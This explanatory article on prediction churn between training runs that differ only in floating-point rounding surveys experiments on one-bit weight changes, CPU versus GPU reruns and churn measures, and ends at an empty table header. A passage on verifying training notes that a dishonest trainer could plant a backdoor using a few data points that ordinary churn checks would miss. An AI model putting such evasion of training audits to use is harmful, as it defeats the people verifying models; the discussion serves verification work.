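# Prediction churn between training runs that differ only in numerical noise

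## How identical training runs come to differ, and how the difference is measured

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two machine-learning models give different predictions, whether right or wrong. If two image classifiers label the same 10,000 photographs and disagree on 500, their churn is 5%. Some churn is expected when, for instance, a company replaces a model with one trained on newer data. But churn also appears between models that might be expected to be identical because they were trained with the same code, data, settings and random seed (the number that determines a program's "random" choices). Such models usually reach nearly the same accuracy but still disagree on many inputs.

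A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights and improves them over many small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, scores the errors with a loss function, calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each weight (the gradient), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Nearly all of this work is multiplying numbers and adding up the products. Two runs with the same seed often differ on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the training, even though in theory the second should repeat the first exactly.

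This matters to anyone who retrains a model that people rely on. One model may flag a patient's scan that its twin clears, even though both are 94% accurate. Such disagreements also matter to verifiers, who check whether a developer trained a model as claimed, often by repeating some or all of the training.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers hold most real numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. Suppose the format keeps three significant digits, and a program has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 = 1234 rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238 rounds to 1240. The order of the additions changes the total by 10. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal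 a + (b + c).

Real formats keep more digits, so the discrepancies are usually tiny, though an extreme case can lose the answer entirely. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines gives an example where (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Its engineers also took eight numbers that cancel to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added a million random numbers in their original order and again in shuffled order. The totals they list differ by less than a trillionth.

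A difference of a trillionth matters only because it can grow during training. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a discrepancy in the last digit of one weight at step 10 changes the gradient at step 11, and the effect can grow for the rest of the run. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing one bit of the starting weights is enough to produce a very different final model.

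### Why the order changes

A processor that adds numbers one after another always rounds in the same places. A GPU instead splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, then combines their partial sums.

On a single machine, the clearest source of variation is the atomic add, an instruction that many cores use to add their contributions to one running total. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is added, but the order depends on which core finishes first. The software can also vary, because a framework such as PyTorch may have several kernels (small GPU programs) for the same operation and sometimes picks one by timing them during the run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that two mathematically equal kernels can still return different bits, so picking a different kernel can change the rounding.

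Most of the common GPU operations give exactly the same result each time they run on the same inputs. Thinking Machines, for example, multiplied the same pair of matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. But training uses some operations that don't repeat exactly, such as the gradient computation in FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of the attention mechanism in language models.

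A single such operation is enough to make every run unique. Shanmugavelu and colleagues did 1,000 noise-only training runs of a small network that sorts scientific papers into seven subjects. The data, settings and seeds were identical, and the runs differed only in rounding, because one PyTorch operation, index_add, was free to vary. After ten passes over the data, no two models had the same weights. Yet all of them reached similar loss values, and when the researchers ran the trained models deterministically, the outputs differed on average by only about four parts in a million. Different weights therefore do not mean different behaviour, at least in a small network after a short training run.

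The order of additions differs between GPU models even if each card gives the same result every time. Cards have different numbers and sizes of compute units, and software divides the work to suit them, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. To add eight numbers, one card might add the first four in sequence, do the same with the last four, and combine the two halves. Another might add four pairs and then combine the pairs, which would round the sums at different points. Two GPU architectures are also not guaranteed to use the same kernel, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), and NVIDIA's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, handle their internal sums in undocumented ways that vary between chip generations.

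Results can differ even when the order of operations is the same. Hardware can compute a × b + c with one instruction that rounds once or with two that each round, and compilers for different chips make different choices. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Gensyn on an auditable language model, uses such cases to distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation returns the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one returns the same bits on any machine. The "deterministic mode" in most frameworks provides only determinism, so a verifier using a different graphics card may still get different bits.

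Numerical noise can be avoided. Yang and colleagues report that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end. Its developers replaced NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library with their own and gave parts of the chip separate buffers, which the software sums in a fixed order. This took a lot of engineering, and most published comparisons of training runs use ordinary tools instead.

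### Numerical noise and algorithmic noise

Most pairs of runs differ in more than rounding, because developers put randomness into training on purpose. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists four sources of this algorithmic noise: random initial weights, data augmentation (random changes to the training examples, such as crops and colour shifts), the shuffled order of the data, and layers with a random element, such as dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each step. Numerical noise, which the paper calls implementation noise, comes only from rounding and the order of arithmetic in hardware and software.

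In principle, an experimenter can isolate numerical noise by fixing the seed, and algorithmic noise by using deterministic software and varying the seed. The separation is slightly imperfect in practice, because shuffling the data also changes the order in which the hardware adds up the examples' contributions, which introduces some numerical noise. Keeping the same seed also doesn't guarantee the same random numbers on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Someone who moves a run to another kind of chip and keeps the seed may therefore change the initial weights without noticing, which adds algorithmic noise to a comparison meant to contain only numerical noise.

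The distinction matters for interpreting almost every number in this field. If two models trained with different seeds disagree on 10% of inputs, we can't attribute that 10% to rounding.

### Churn, and why accuracy does not reveal it

The word churn comes from work on successive versions of a classifier, where *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) used it for the disagreement between their predictions. In the paper's experiments, the new version had more training data. On one benchmark it had 5,000 examples with 89 features each, compared with 4,000 examples with 84 features for the old version. Such an update should change some predictions, because it should correct mistakes. The paper objected to the changes that cancel out, with gains on some inputs and losses on others, because they confuse users and make it harder to tell whether the new version is better.

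Churn from noise has no new data behind it, so there is no improvement to set against the changed predictions. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, also at Google, carried the term over to this case. They held the architecture and the data fixed and asked what else makes models disagree. (They note that Madani and colleagues had already studied the same quantity in 2004, as "disagreement", to estimate how well models generalise.)

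The definition is the same in both settings. A classifier gives each input a probability for every class, and its prediction ŷ is the class with the highest probability. For two models and a random input X,

churn = P[ ŷ₁(X) ≠ ŷ₂(X) ].

On a finite test set, churn is the number of inputs on which the two runs' predictions disagree, divided by the total number of inputs. Measuring it doesn't require labelled data.

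Churn's relation to accuracy depends on which model is right when the two disagree. Let a be the share of inputs on which only the first model is right, b the share on which only the second is right, and c the share on which both are wrong in different ways. Churn is a + b + c. The difference in accuracy is a − b, so equal gains and losses cancel out and c has no effect. Churn is at least the difference between the two error rates, since a + b + c cannot be smaller than a − b or b − a. It is at most the sum of the error rates, because two different predictions cannot both be right, so every disagreement includes at least one error.

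Two models that are each 90% accurate on 10,000 images make 1,000 errors apiece, but they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2,000 images. They disagree on none if they misclassify the same images and give the same wrong labels. They disagree on 1,000 if they misclassify the same images but always give different wrong labels, and on 2,000 if they never misclassify the same image.

Cormier and colleagues work through a similar case, in which two models have accuracies of 90% and 91% and churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Labelling 10 of the disagreements is enough to establish that the second model is better if churn is 1%, but it takes almost 1,000 if churn is 19%.

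Churn between real pairs of models falls between these extremes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten classifiers on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, and all reached about 76% accuracy. At that accuracy, two models could disagree on up to about 48% of the images, but on average they disagreed on 15.2%. The runs differed in initial weights, data order and augmentation, so this figure reflects both algorithmic and numerical noise.

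A sceptic could reply that churn exaggerates. It is an all-or-nothing count. If one model gives 51% to "cat" and 49% to "dog", and the other gives 49% and 51%, churn records a full disagreement although the models hardly differ. It errs in the other direction too: a fall from 99% cat to 55% cat leaves the label alone and counts for nothing. So Bhojanapalli and colleagues define surrogate churn, which compares the whole probability vectors p₁ and p₂:

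surrogate churn = ½ · E ‖ (p₁ / max p₁)^α − (p₂ / max p₂)^α ‖₁.

The formula divides each vector by its largest entry, so that the top class gets 1, and raises every entry to the power α. It then sums the absolute differences between the two vectors, halves the total, and averages over inputs (the E). With α = 1, the near-tie above contributes only 0.04, while the drop from 99% to 55% contributes 0.40. As α grows, every entry below 1 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the top class, and the measure approaches ordinary churn.

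On the ImageNet models, surrogate churn with α = 1 was 35.0%. The paper concludes that the probabilities had changed substantially, and that the churn did not come only from inputs whose top classes were nearly tied. The 35.0% is not a share of inputs, and with many classes a single input can contribute more than 1.

### Weights, outputs and scores

Churn belongs to one of three families of measure that researchers use to compare trained models.

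Weight distance is the Euclidean (L2) distance between two models' lists of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Zhuang and colleagues first scale each list to length 1, so that networks of different sizes fit on one chart; the distance then lies between 0 and 2. They note that reordering a network's internal units can produce a large weight distance without changing its behaviour, but think this is extremely unlikely to happen between real runs. The strictest comparison of weights is whether the models are bit-identical, and comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of their files shows this.

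To measure output agreement, researchers run both models on the same inputs and compare their outputs one by one. Churn is the simplest such measure, and surrogate churn is a finer one. Shanmugavelu and colleagues compare the individual numbers in the outputs, calculating the share that differ at all and the average relative size of the differences. These measures don't require access to the weights or a shared architecture, but the results depend on the inputs chosen.

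An aggregate metric, such as accuracy or average loss, gives each model one score over a test set, and researchers compare runs by comparing these scores. For several runs, they usually report the standard deviation of the scores, which Zhuang and colleagues compute over ten runs in most settings. The scores and their standard deviation can also be computed on part of a test set, such as one class of images or one group of people. Unlike churn, accuracy can only be computed when the correct answers are known.

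### What a verifier has to get right

Srivastava and colleagues describe an education start-up that pays a service to adapt a language model to its own teaching material. The service could slip in examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden response to particular prompts), or save money by training less than it promised. If the start-up suspects this, it can ask an auditor to repeat the training and compare results. A judge may then penalise the service for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm.

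Those two penalties match the two things any comparison has to do, which are to accept an honest rerun and reject a dishonest one. A test can easily do one of these alone, either by passing every run or by requiring bit-identical weights, which catches any change to them. Numerical noise makes it hard to do both, because an honest auditor with a different GPU ends up with different weights, and the strict test then rejects an honest run. Srivastava and colleagues try to make exact comparison workable by having the trainer log certain rounding decisions for the auditor to copy.

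A verifier without such help has to pick a tolerance, starting from the noise floor, which is the difference that the chosen measure shows between two honest runs. Honest reruns fail if the tolerance is below the floor, but a tolerance above it passes any manipulation whose effect is smaller than the tolerance. If honest reruns showed 4% churn, a trainer who had tampered with the answers to one input in a thousand would be hard to detect by counting disagreements. Donaghy and colleagues raise this objection to approximate checks in general, since an attacker can add a backdoor with only a few data points. Such a backdoor might cause no churn on an ordinary test set, because none of the inputs contains the trigger.

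## Changing one bit of one weight

A verifier's tolerance depends on the noise floor, so the verifier needs to know how much churn rounding causes by itself and whether a change of seed would cause more. Summers and Dinneen measured both in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. When a modified model's accuracy rises by a fraction of a point, researchers often struggle to tell whether the modification helped or the run was lucky. They usually train many copies of each version to find out, which takes a lot of compute, and Summers and Dinneen wanted to know which kind of randomness makes this necessary.

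### One source of randomness at a time

Their protocol gives each source of randomness its own seed. To test one source, they train 100 models, each with a different value for that seed, and keep the other seeds fixed. When they test the initial weights, for example, all 100 runs train on the same images in the same order with the same crops and flips, but start from different random weights.

Fixing random seeds does not remove numerical noise. In these experiments the noise came from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, which by default gives up exact repeatability for speed. Users can switch the noise off, which reduces speed by about 15%, and Summers and Dinneen did so whenever they tested another source of variation. To test cuDNN itself, they repeated the same training 100 times with all the seeds fixed and the noise on, so the runs differed only in numerical noise.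 The noise in any single operation was small, changing the output by 0.003% in one test.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The model was a ResNet-14, an image classifier with 14 layers. After 500 epochs (passes through the training images), it was about 90% accurate.

| What varied between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of loss | Churn | Accuracy gained by averaging two models (points) |
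|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 0.0074 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 0.0082 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 0.0072 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| cuDNN noise only | 0.22 | 0.0083 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 0.0072 | 10.7% | 1.82 |

The rows are nearly the same. The standard deviations of accuracy have error bars of 0.01 or 0.02, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.26 deserves little attention. More surprisingly, the last row is close to the others, although it should be well above them if each source added its own share of the churn.

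In the cuDNN row, accuracy is also a poor measure of churn. Its standard deviation is 0.22 points, so two models that differ only in noise typically differ by about 25 correct answers out of 10,000. But they give different labels to about 1,050 images (10.5%). At this accuracy, at most 20% of the labels could differ, so rounding alone produced more than half of the possible churn.

The last column comes from a test of whether the models had learned different things. Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of two models and measured how much more accurate the average was than the individual models. Averaging two copies of the same model would gain nothing, but averaging two noise-only models gained 1.76 points, almost as much as averaging two models that shared no seeds. They also compared the networks' internal activations layer by layer and again found only small differences between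 the sources.

In this setup, a verifier who reruns training with the right seeds gets a model that disagrees with the original on 10.5% of the test images, while a run with entirely different seeds disagrees on 10.7%. The verifier therefore can't use churn or accuracy to tell whether a trainer used the seeds they declared. Every run used the same data, so the experiment doesn't show whether churn could reveal something more serious, such as altered training data.

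One weakness of the protocol is that the results might depend slightly on the value chosen for the "constant" seeds, which is usually 1. Summers and Dinneen repeated some of the experiments with the constants at 2 and 3 and reached the same general conclusions. Trying every combination would have taken too much compute.

### The smallest possible change

Strangely, an error of 0.003% in an operation matters as much as a new set of initial weights. To find out why, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect.

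They trained a ResNet-14 with every source of randomness fixed and cuDNN in deterministic mode. Then they trained it again the same way, except that they moved one random weight in the first layer to the next value that the 32-bit number format can hold, which changes only the last bit. In their example, −0.0066514308 becomes −0.0066514313, a change of about one part in 14 million.

After the first epoch, the two models had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56%, a gap of 0.18 points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after the second epoch (33.45% and 31.12%) and 10.42 points after the third (41.27% and 30.85%).

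Each epoch had about 98 training steps, so this took fewer than 300. The altered weight affects the input to every later layer, so after a single step weights all over the network can differ slightly. Growth of 6% per step would be enough to multiply a discrepancy more than ten million times over three epochs. (That rate is only an illustration. The paper does not report one.)

The ten-point gap is less dramatic than it looks, because both networks had barely begun to learn. By the end of training, the altered model was 90.12% accurate and the original 90.0%, with losses of 0.343 and 0.352. The paper calls these results "substantially different", which is true relative to the size of the change, because the loss moved about 18 million times as far as the weight did. But both gaps are ordinary for two runs with different seeds, so we can't conclude much from one pair of runs.

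The stronger evidence comes from 100 runs, each with a different weight moved up or down by one bit. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and two of the models disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. Averaging two of them raised accuracy by 1.82 points. Changing one bit of one weight therefore had about as much effect as changing all the weights, the data order and the augmentation together.

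These runs imitate numerical noise with a single rounding-sized error at the start and no further disturbance. They are not noise-only runs, because the error was introduced deliberately and the arithmetic was deterministic.

The rows probably match because of saturation. If small differences keep growing until two runs are as far apart as any two independent runs, the size of the original difference and the number of sources stop mattering. The differences need enough training to grow this much. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that when training is short, altering one weight causes clearly less churn than using new seeds.

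Summers and Dinneen tried different learning rates, several momentum settings (momentum carries part of each update into the next), the Adam optimizer, and a cap on gradient size. None of these changes made training more stable without hurting performance, although averaging several models did reduce churn. When all sources of randomness varied, churn stayed between 10.6% and 11.4% for training runs of 50 to 2,000 epochs.

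### Other networks and other data

The one-bit experiment gave similar results in most of the other settings. The table compares churn between runs that differ in one bit with churn between runs in which every source of randomness varies.

| Model and data | One bit changed | All sources varied |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
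| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Recurrent language model, Penn Treebank | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| One hidden layer, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |

The ImageNet result matters because ImageNet photographs are larger and far more varied, and the networks were about 72% accurate. Flipping one bit made the networks disagree on about a fifth of the images, while the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.09 points. However, this comparison has the fewest runs, with 20 per row instead of 100.

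Penn Treebank is a small collection of English text, and the language model was a quasi-recurrent network, which reads text in sequence. Churn here is the share of positions at which two models rank a different word as the most likely next one. New initial weights gave 17.3% churn, and so did new seeds for dropout and the other random operations in training. Changing one bit gave 17.7%, slightly more than all sources together. A single source should not exceed the total, so the difference is probably a product of the arbitrary fixed seeds and the limited number of runs. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, averaged about 75, with a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.20.

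The equality clearly fails on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks were about 99% accurate, and one-bit runs disagreed on 30 images in 10,000, compared with 54 when only the initial weights changed and 56 when everything varied. The gap was proportionally wider for the gain from averaging two models, which was 0.011 points for one-bit runs and 0.068 when everything varied. Summers and Dinneen suggest that the size of the effect depends partly on the model's design and capacity and on how far it overfits (fits peculiarities of its training examples), but they did not test this directly.

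Churn was also lower in wider networks. Across versions of the ResNet-14 with between an eighth and eight times the usual number of units per layer, churn with all sources varied fell from 40.8% in the narrowest to 3.8% in the widest, and churn from changing one bit fell from 38.0% to 3.8%. Wider networks are also more accurate, and fewer errors leave less room for disagreement, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to width itself.

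### The linear model as a control

The linear model in the last row of the table has no hidden layers and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. Its loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys for different runs to settle in, and with a suitable learning-rate schedule every run approaches the same minimum.

After one-bit changes, the linear models all made the same test predictions, and their losses had a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁷. Convexity explains why the runs should end in the same place, but they also stayed close together throughout training, with a spread in loss at least five orders of magnitude below that of a network with one hidden layer.

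The control makes it less likely that a mistake in the experiment caused the churn. Any randomness not controlled by the fixed seeds should have affected the linear models too. The control doesn't rule out every such source of randomness, because a linear model uses fewer kinds of operation than a ResNet, but it suggests that the effect of the changed bit grows within the network.

Adding one hidden layer restored the sensitivity, so a network does not need to be deep to be sensitive. With a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input, one-bit runs disagreed on 23.4% of the images. The spread in loss rose quickly over the first few epochs and fell only much later, as the weights settled. With a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, one-bit runs disagreed on 6.4%, about half of the 12.7% for all sources, so a hidden layer does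 not guarantee that one bit has the full effect.

The linear model also shows that churn can exist without this kind of sensitivity. Linear models with different initial weights disagreed on only 0.5% of the images, but those where everything varied disagreed on 5.5%. Most of that disagreement must come from the data order, the augmentation or cuDNN noise. The experiment doesn't separate them, but the first two probably caused most of it, because they keep pushing the weights in different directions until training ends.

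### Does every disturbance have the full effect?

Summers and Dinneen conclude that any source of randomness that alters the weights must produce at least as much variability as changing one bit of one weight, because that is the smallest change possible.

The argument explains the CIFAR-10 results well, and the cuDNN row supports it directly. But generalizing from "one bit at the start" to "any change" assumes that a larger or later disturbance has at least as much effect as a tiny early one, and that training goes on long enough. The second assumption fails in the short noise-only runs by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, which produced models with different weights but almost identical outputs.

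Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They trained a transformer with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps, saving its state along the way. From a saved state, they continued training twice on the same batches, once with the weights unchanged and once after a small random disturbance to them. A typical disturbance moved the weights by a hundred-thousandth of their overall size, far more than changing one bit of one weight would.

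Disturbing the state saved at step 2,000 led the two continuations to disagree on the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at about 27% of positions after 1,000 more steps. For the state saved at step 4,000, the figure was 1% to 1.5%. The average loss differed by at most 0.06 in either case. So even a disturbance much larger than one bit can have almost no effect on predictions at some points in training.

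The simplest explanation is that the training steps shrink as the learning rate falls over the run. Across ten saved states, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far apart the two continuations' updates ended up, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed for this purpose. Summers and Dinneen also saw variability decline gradually when randomness began later in training, while Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, report a rapid decline.

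A noisy operation does not always produce a different model. Liu and colleagues note that rounding can erase a sufficiently small change when the computer stores the result. If rounding erases a discrepancy in an intermediate sum, the discrepancy never reaches the weights, and the runs remain bit-identical. This is consistent with Summers and Dinneen's claim, which covers only disturbances that change the weights.

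In most of the setups tested, long training runs were extremely sensitive to a one-bit change made at the start. In those cases, a verifier should expect numerical noise alone to cause about as much churn as a change of seed. In other cases it could cause much less, and a verifier would have to measure how much.

Direct evidence about numerical noise is also limited, because only the ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 has results for cuDNN noise alone. On ImageNet, MNIST and Penn Treebank, the one-bit runs serve as a substitute, but a single error at the start may not have the same effect as rounding noise at every step. The CIFAR-10 experiments all used V100 GPUs, so the cuDNN figure covers only repeated runs on the same type of GPU. An auditor using a different type might see more noise.

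Summers and Dinneen did not study large transformers, which they name as a subject for future work. Some later evidence on algorithmic noise fits their pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs per setting of a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to tell these values apart, and none of the settings isolates numerical noise. Liu and colleagues also disturbed a model of 1.5 billion parameters while continuing its training from a published checkpoint, and found about 2.3% churn after 1,000 steps. That is well below the 27% in their small model, but the larger model had already completed most of its training. We therefore can't infer much from the comparison about the effect of a rounding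 error at the start of a run of that size.

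## The same run repeated on a CPU and on a GPU

When Summers and Dinneen repeated a training run on CIFAR-10, numerical noise alone caused 10.5% churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 3.7% on the same images with a similar network. When they repeated the training on a CPU, the arithmetic was identical every time and churn was zero. Both studies found that rounding alone can make models disagree, but they differ on how much of the usual churn it can produce.

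### The experiment

The network was a ResNet-32, a deeper version of the ResNet-14 in the one-bit study. The researchers could fix its initial weights, its training data, or both. To fix the data, they generated and stored the batches for all epochs in advance, with the random crops and flips already applied, so each run trained on the same pixels in the same order. They compared five runs in each setting.

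| What the runs shared | Churn, CPU | Churn, GPU | Surrogate churn, CPU | Surrogate churn, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data order and augmentation | 7.87% | 7.73% | 9.13% | 9.03% |
| Initial weights | 5.74% | 5.85% | 6.71% | 6.78% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 4.27% |

CPU runs that shared neither had 7.96% churn. Average accuracy was between 91.5% and 91.8% in all of these settings, so it did not reflect the differences in churn.

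The noise-only GPU runs in the bottom row disagreed on about 370 of the 10,000 test images, while their accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points, or ten images. The CPU runs in the same row are the control, and they had identical weights after 10,000 training steps. If the researchers had forgotten to fix some source of randomness, the CPU models would probably have differed too. The GPU weights diverged within 100 steps, which is about two of the 450 epochs at the batch size of 1,024 images listed for the paper's CIFAR experiments.

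Numerical noise had no visible effect on churn when something else also varied. With shared initial weights and different data orders, churn was 5.74% on the CPU and 5.85% on the GPU, a gap smaller than the spread of about 0.2 points between pairs of runs. Subtracting one row from another therefore won't give the share of churn due to rounding.

In this setup, a verifier could use churn to tell an honest rerun from one with the wrong data order or the wrong initial weights. An honest rerun on a GPU would disagree with the original on about 3.7% of the images, a rerun with the wrong data order on about 5.9%, and one with the wrong initial weights on about 7.7%. The verifier would need to have measured these figures for this training recipe beforehand. In the one-bit study, the corresponding figures were almost equal.

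### Which predictions change

Inputs on which the model was already nearly undecided can't fully explain the churn between the GPU runs, which had a surrogate churn of 4.27%. If rounding changed predictions only on those inputs, surrogate churn would be very low. For example, a churn of 3.7% made up entirely of 51%-to-49% splits would give a surrogate churn of about 0.15%.

Surrogate churn was between 1.15 and 1.17 times ordinary churn in every setting where the models differed, including the noise-only one. This suggests that rounding causes fewer disagreements than new seeds do in this setup, but of much the same kind. Surrogate churn doesn't show how decisive the changed predictions were, because it also counts shifts in probability on images whose label stayed the same.

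Bhojanapalli and colleagues also measured churn separately on images a model classifies correctly and images it gets wrong. The ten runs per dataset differed in initial weights, data order and augmentation, so the results include algorithmic noise. On CIFAR-10 they used a larger network, ResNet-56.

| Data | Accuracy | Overall churn | Churn on correctly classified images | Churn on misclassified images |
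|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

Correct predictions are much more stable than wrong ones, but they can still change between runs. On ImageNet, a second run would misclassify about one in 17 of the images the first run got right, and correctly classify about as many that the first got wrong. We can also calculate from these figures that when two models disagree, one of them is right about 86% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. Otherwise, both are wrong in different ways.

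### How confidence limits churn

Two models can disagree on an input only if their probabilities differ by enough to overturn the lead of the top class. Bhojanapalli and colleagues express this as a lemma. Let γ be a model's confidence on an input, defined as the highest class probability minus the second highest. Let D be the L1 distance between the two models' probabilities, which is the sum over all classes of the absolute differences. Then

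churn ≤ P[ D > min(γ₁, γ₂) ].

To see why, suppose the first model gives 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", its second choice, so that γ₁ = 0.5. If the second model predicts another class, it must give less to "cat", more to that class, or both, and these changes must add up to at least 0.5. Both count towards D, so D ≥ 0.5. The same argument starting from the second model gives D ≥ γ₂.

The bound is quite loose. For the models to predict different labels, D must be at least γ₁ + γ₂, because the difference between their predictions has to cover both the first model's lead and the second model's opposite lead. A large D also doesn't always change the label. If one model gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1%, and the other gives them 55% and 45%, then D is 0.88 and the smaller γ is 0.10. The bound counts this input as possible churn, although both models predict "cat".

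The lemma suggests reducing churn by making models more confident or by making their probabilities more alike. Neither method depends on the correct answer, so both can also stabilise wrong predictions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Numerical noise alone produced slightly less than half as much churn as fully independent runs in the ResNet-32 experiment, and 98% as much in the ResNet-14 experiment. Both experiments used noise-only runs on GPUs and the same 10,000 test images. The table compares the two training recipes, using the settings that Bhojanapalli and colleagues list for their CIFAR experiments in general.

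| | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Summers and Dinneen |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-32 | ResNet-14 |
| Epochs | 450 | 500 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Training steps (approximate) | 22,000 | 49,000 |
| Highest learning rate | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Divided by 10 at epochs 200, 300 and 400 | Smooth cosine decay |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Runs per setting | 5 | 100 |
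| Churn, noise only | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Churn, everything varied | 8.0% | 10.7% |

The gap of more than four points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with five runs, because churn in the noise-only GPU runs had a spread of only 0.14 points.

Training length is a likely factor, because small differences need time to grow. Jordan repeated the sensitivity test with a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, multiplying one random weight by 1.001 instead of changing its last bit. His training was otherwise deterministic, so this change is a stand-in for hardware noise. In short training runs, the altered and unaltered models disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of test images, while models trained with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After 128 epochs, the two figures were almost equal, at 5.14% and 5.19% respectively.

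Jordan saw the same pattern when he varied one seed at a time. After four epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.38 points if only the initial weights varied and 0.45 if the data order and augmentation varied too. After 64 epochs, the standard deviations were 0.158 and 0.160, with 4,000 runs for each figure. He also reports, without giving figures, that changing only the numerical precision of the first training step, which is closer to real numerical noise, had an effect similar to altering a weight.

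Training duration matters, but it doesn't resolve the conflict, whether measured in epochs or steps. The ResNet-32 trained for 450 epochs, far more than the 128 that were enough in Jordan's experiment. It also trained for slightly more steps than Summers and Dinneen used when they repeated their one-bit test with 200 epochs, or about 20,000 steps. In that test, one-bit churn was 10.3%, compared with 10.6% when everything varied.

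The learning rate is harder to rule out. Summers and Dinneen tried maximum rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. At each rate, changing the data order caused almost the same churn as changing the initial weights (11.6% and 11.7% at the lowest rate). But they did not go as high as 1.0 or use a schedule with sudden drops. The difference in rates is also smaller than it looks, because larger batches usually go with higher rates, and the rates are much closer relative to batch size.

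The one-bit study found nearly the full effect at every ResNet depth it tested, from 6 to 18 layers, but it did not test a ResNet-32. The clear exceptions were much simpler networks.

On a CPU, with no numerical noise, ResNet-32 runs with the same initial weights but different data orders had 5.74% churn, compared with 7.96% for fully independent runs. Changing the data order is a large disturbance that continues throughout training, and in the ResNet-14 experiment it was enough to make runs independent. Differences in GPU noise are therefore not the main reason the two studies disagree. Something about the ResNet-32 recipe lets the initial weights influence the final predictions even after hundreds of epochs, and neither study explains what.

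Other studies also disagree about whether data order or initial weights matter more. Jordan notes that Fort and colleagues (2019) found data order mattered less when the learning rate was below its best value, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found it mattered more. Changing one bit in a CPU run of the ResNet-32 recipe would be a useful test. Churn near 4% would mean the recipe was responsible, while churn near 8% would mean the type or timing of the GPU noise mattered.

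This question is still open, so numerical noise alone might produce half as much churn as we see between independent runs, or nearly as much, even for two ResNets trained on the same data.

### Reducing churn

The table shows churn before and after applying several methods for making repeated runs agree more. The first three rows come from Bhojanapalli and colleagues and the rest from Summers and Dinneen, whose networks were smaller and had more churn to begin with. The seeds varied in all of these tests, so the results don't show how much the methods would reduce churn caused by numerical noise alone.

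| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Training cost |
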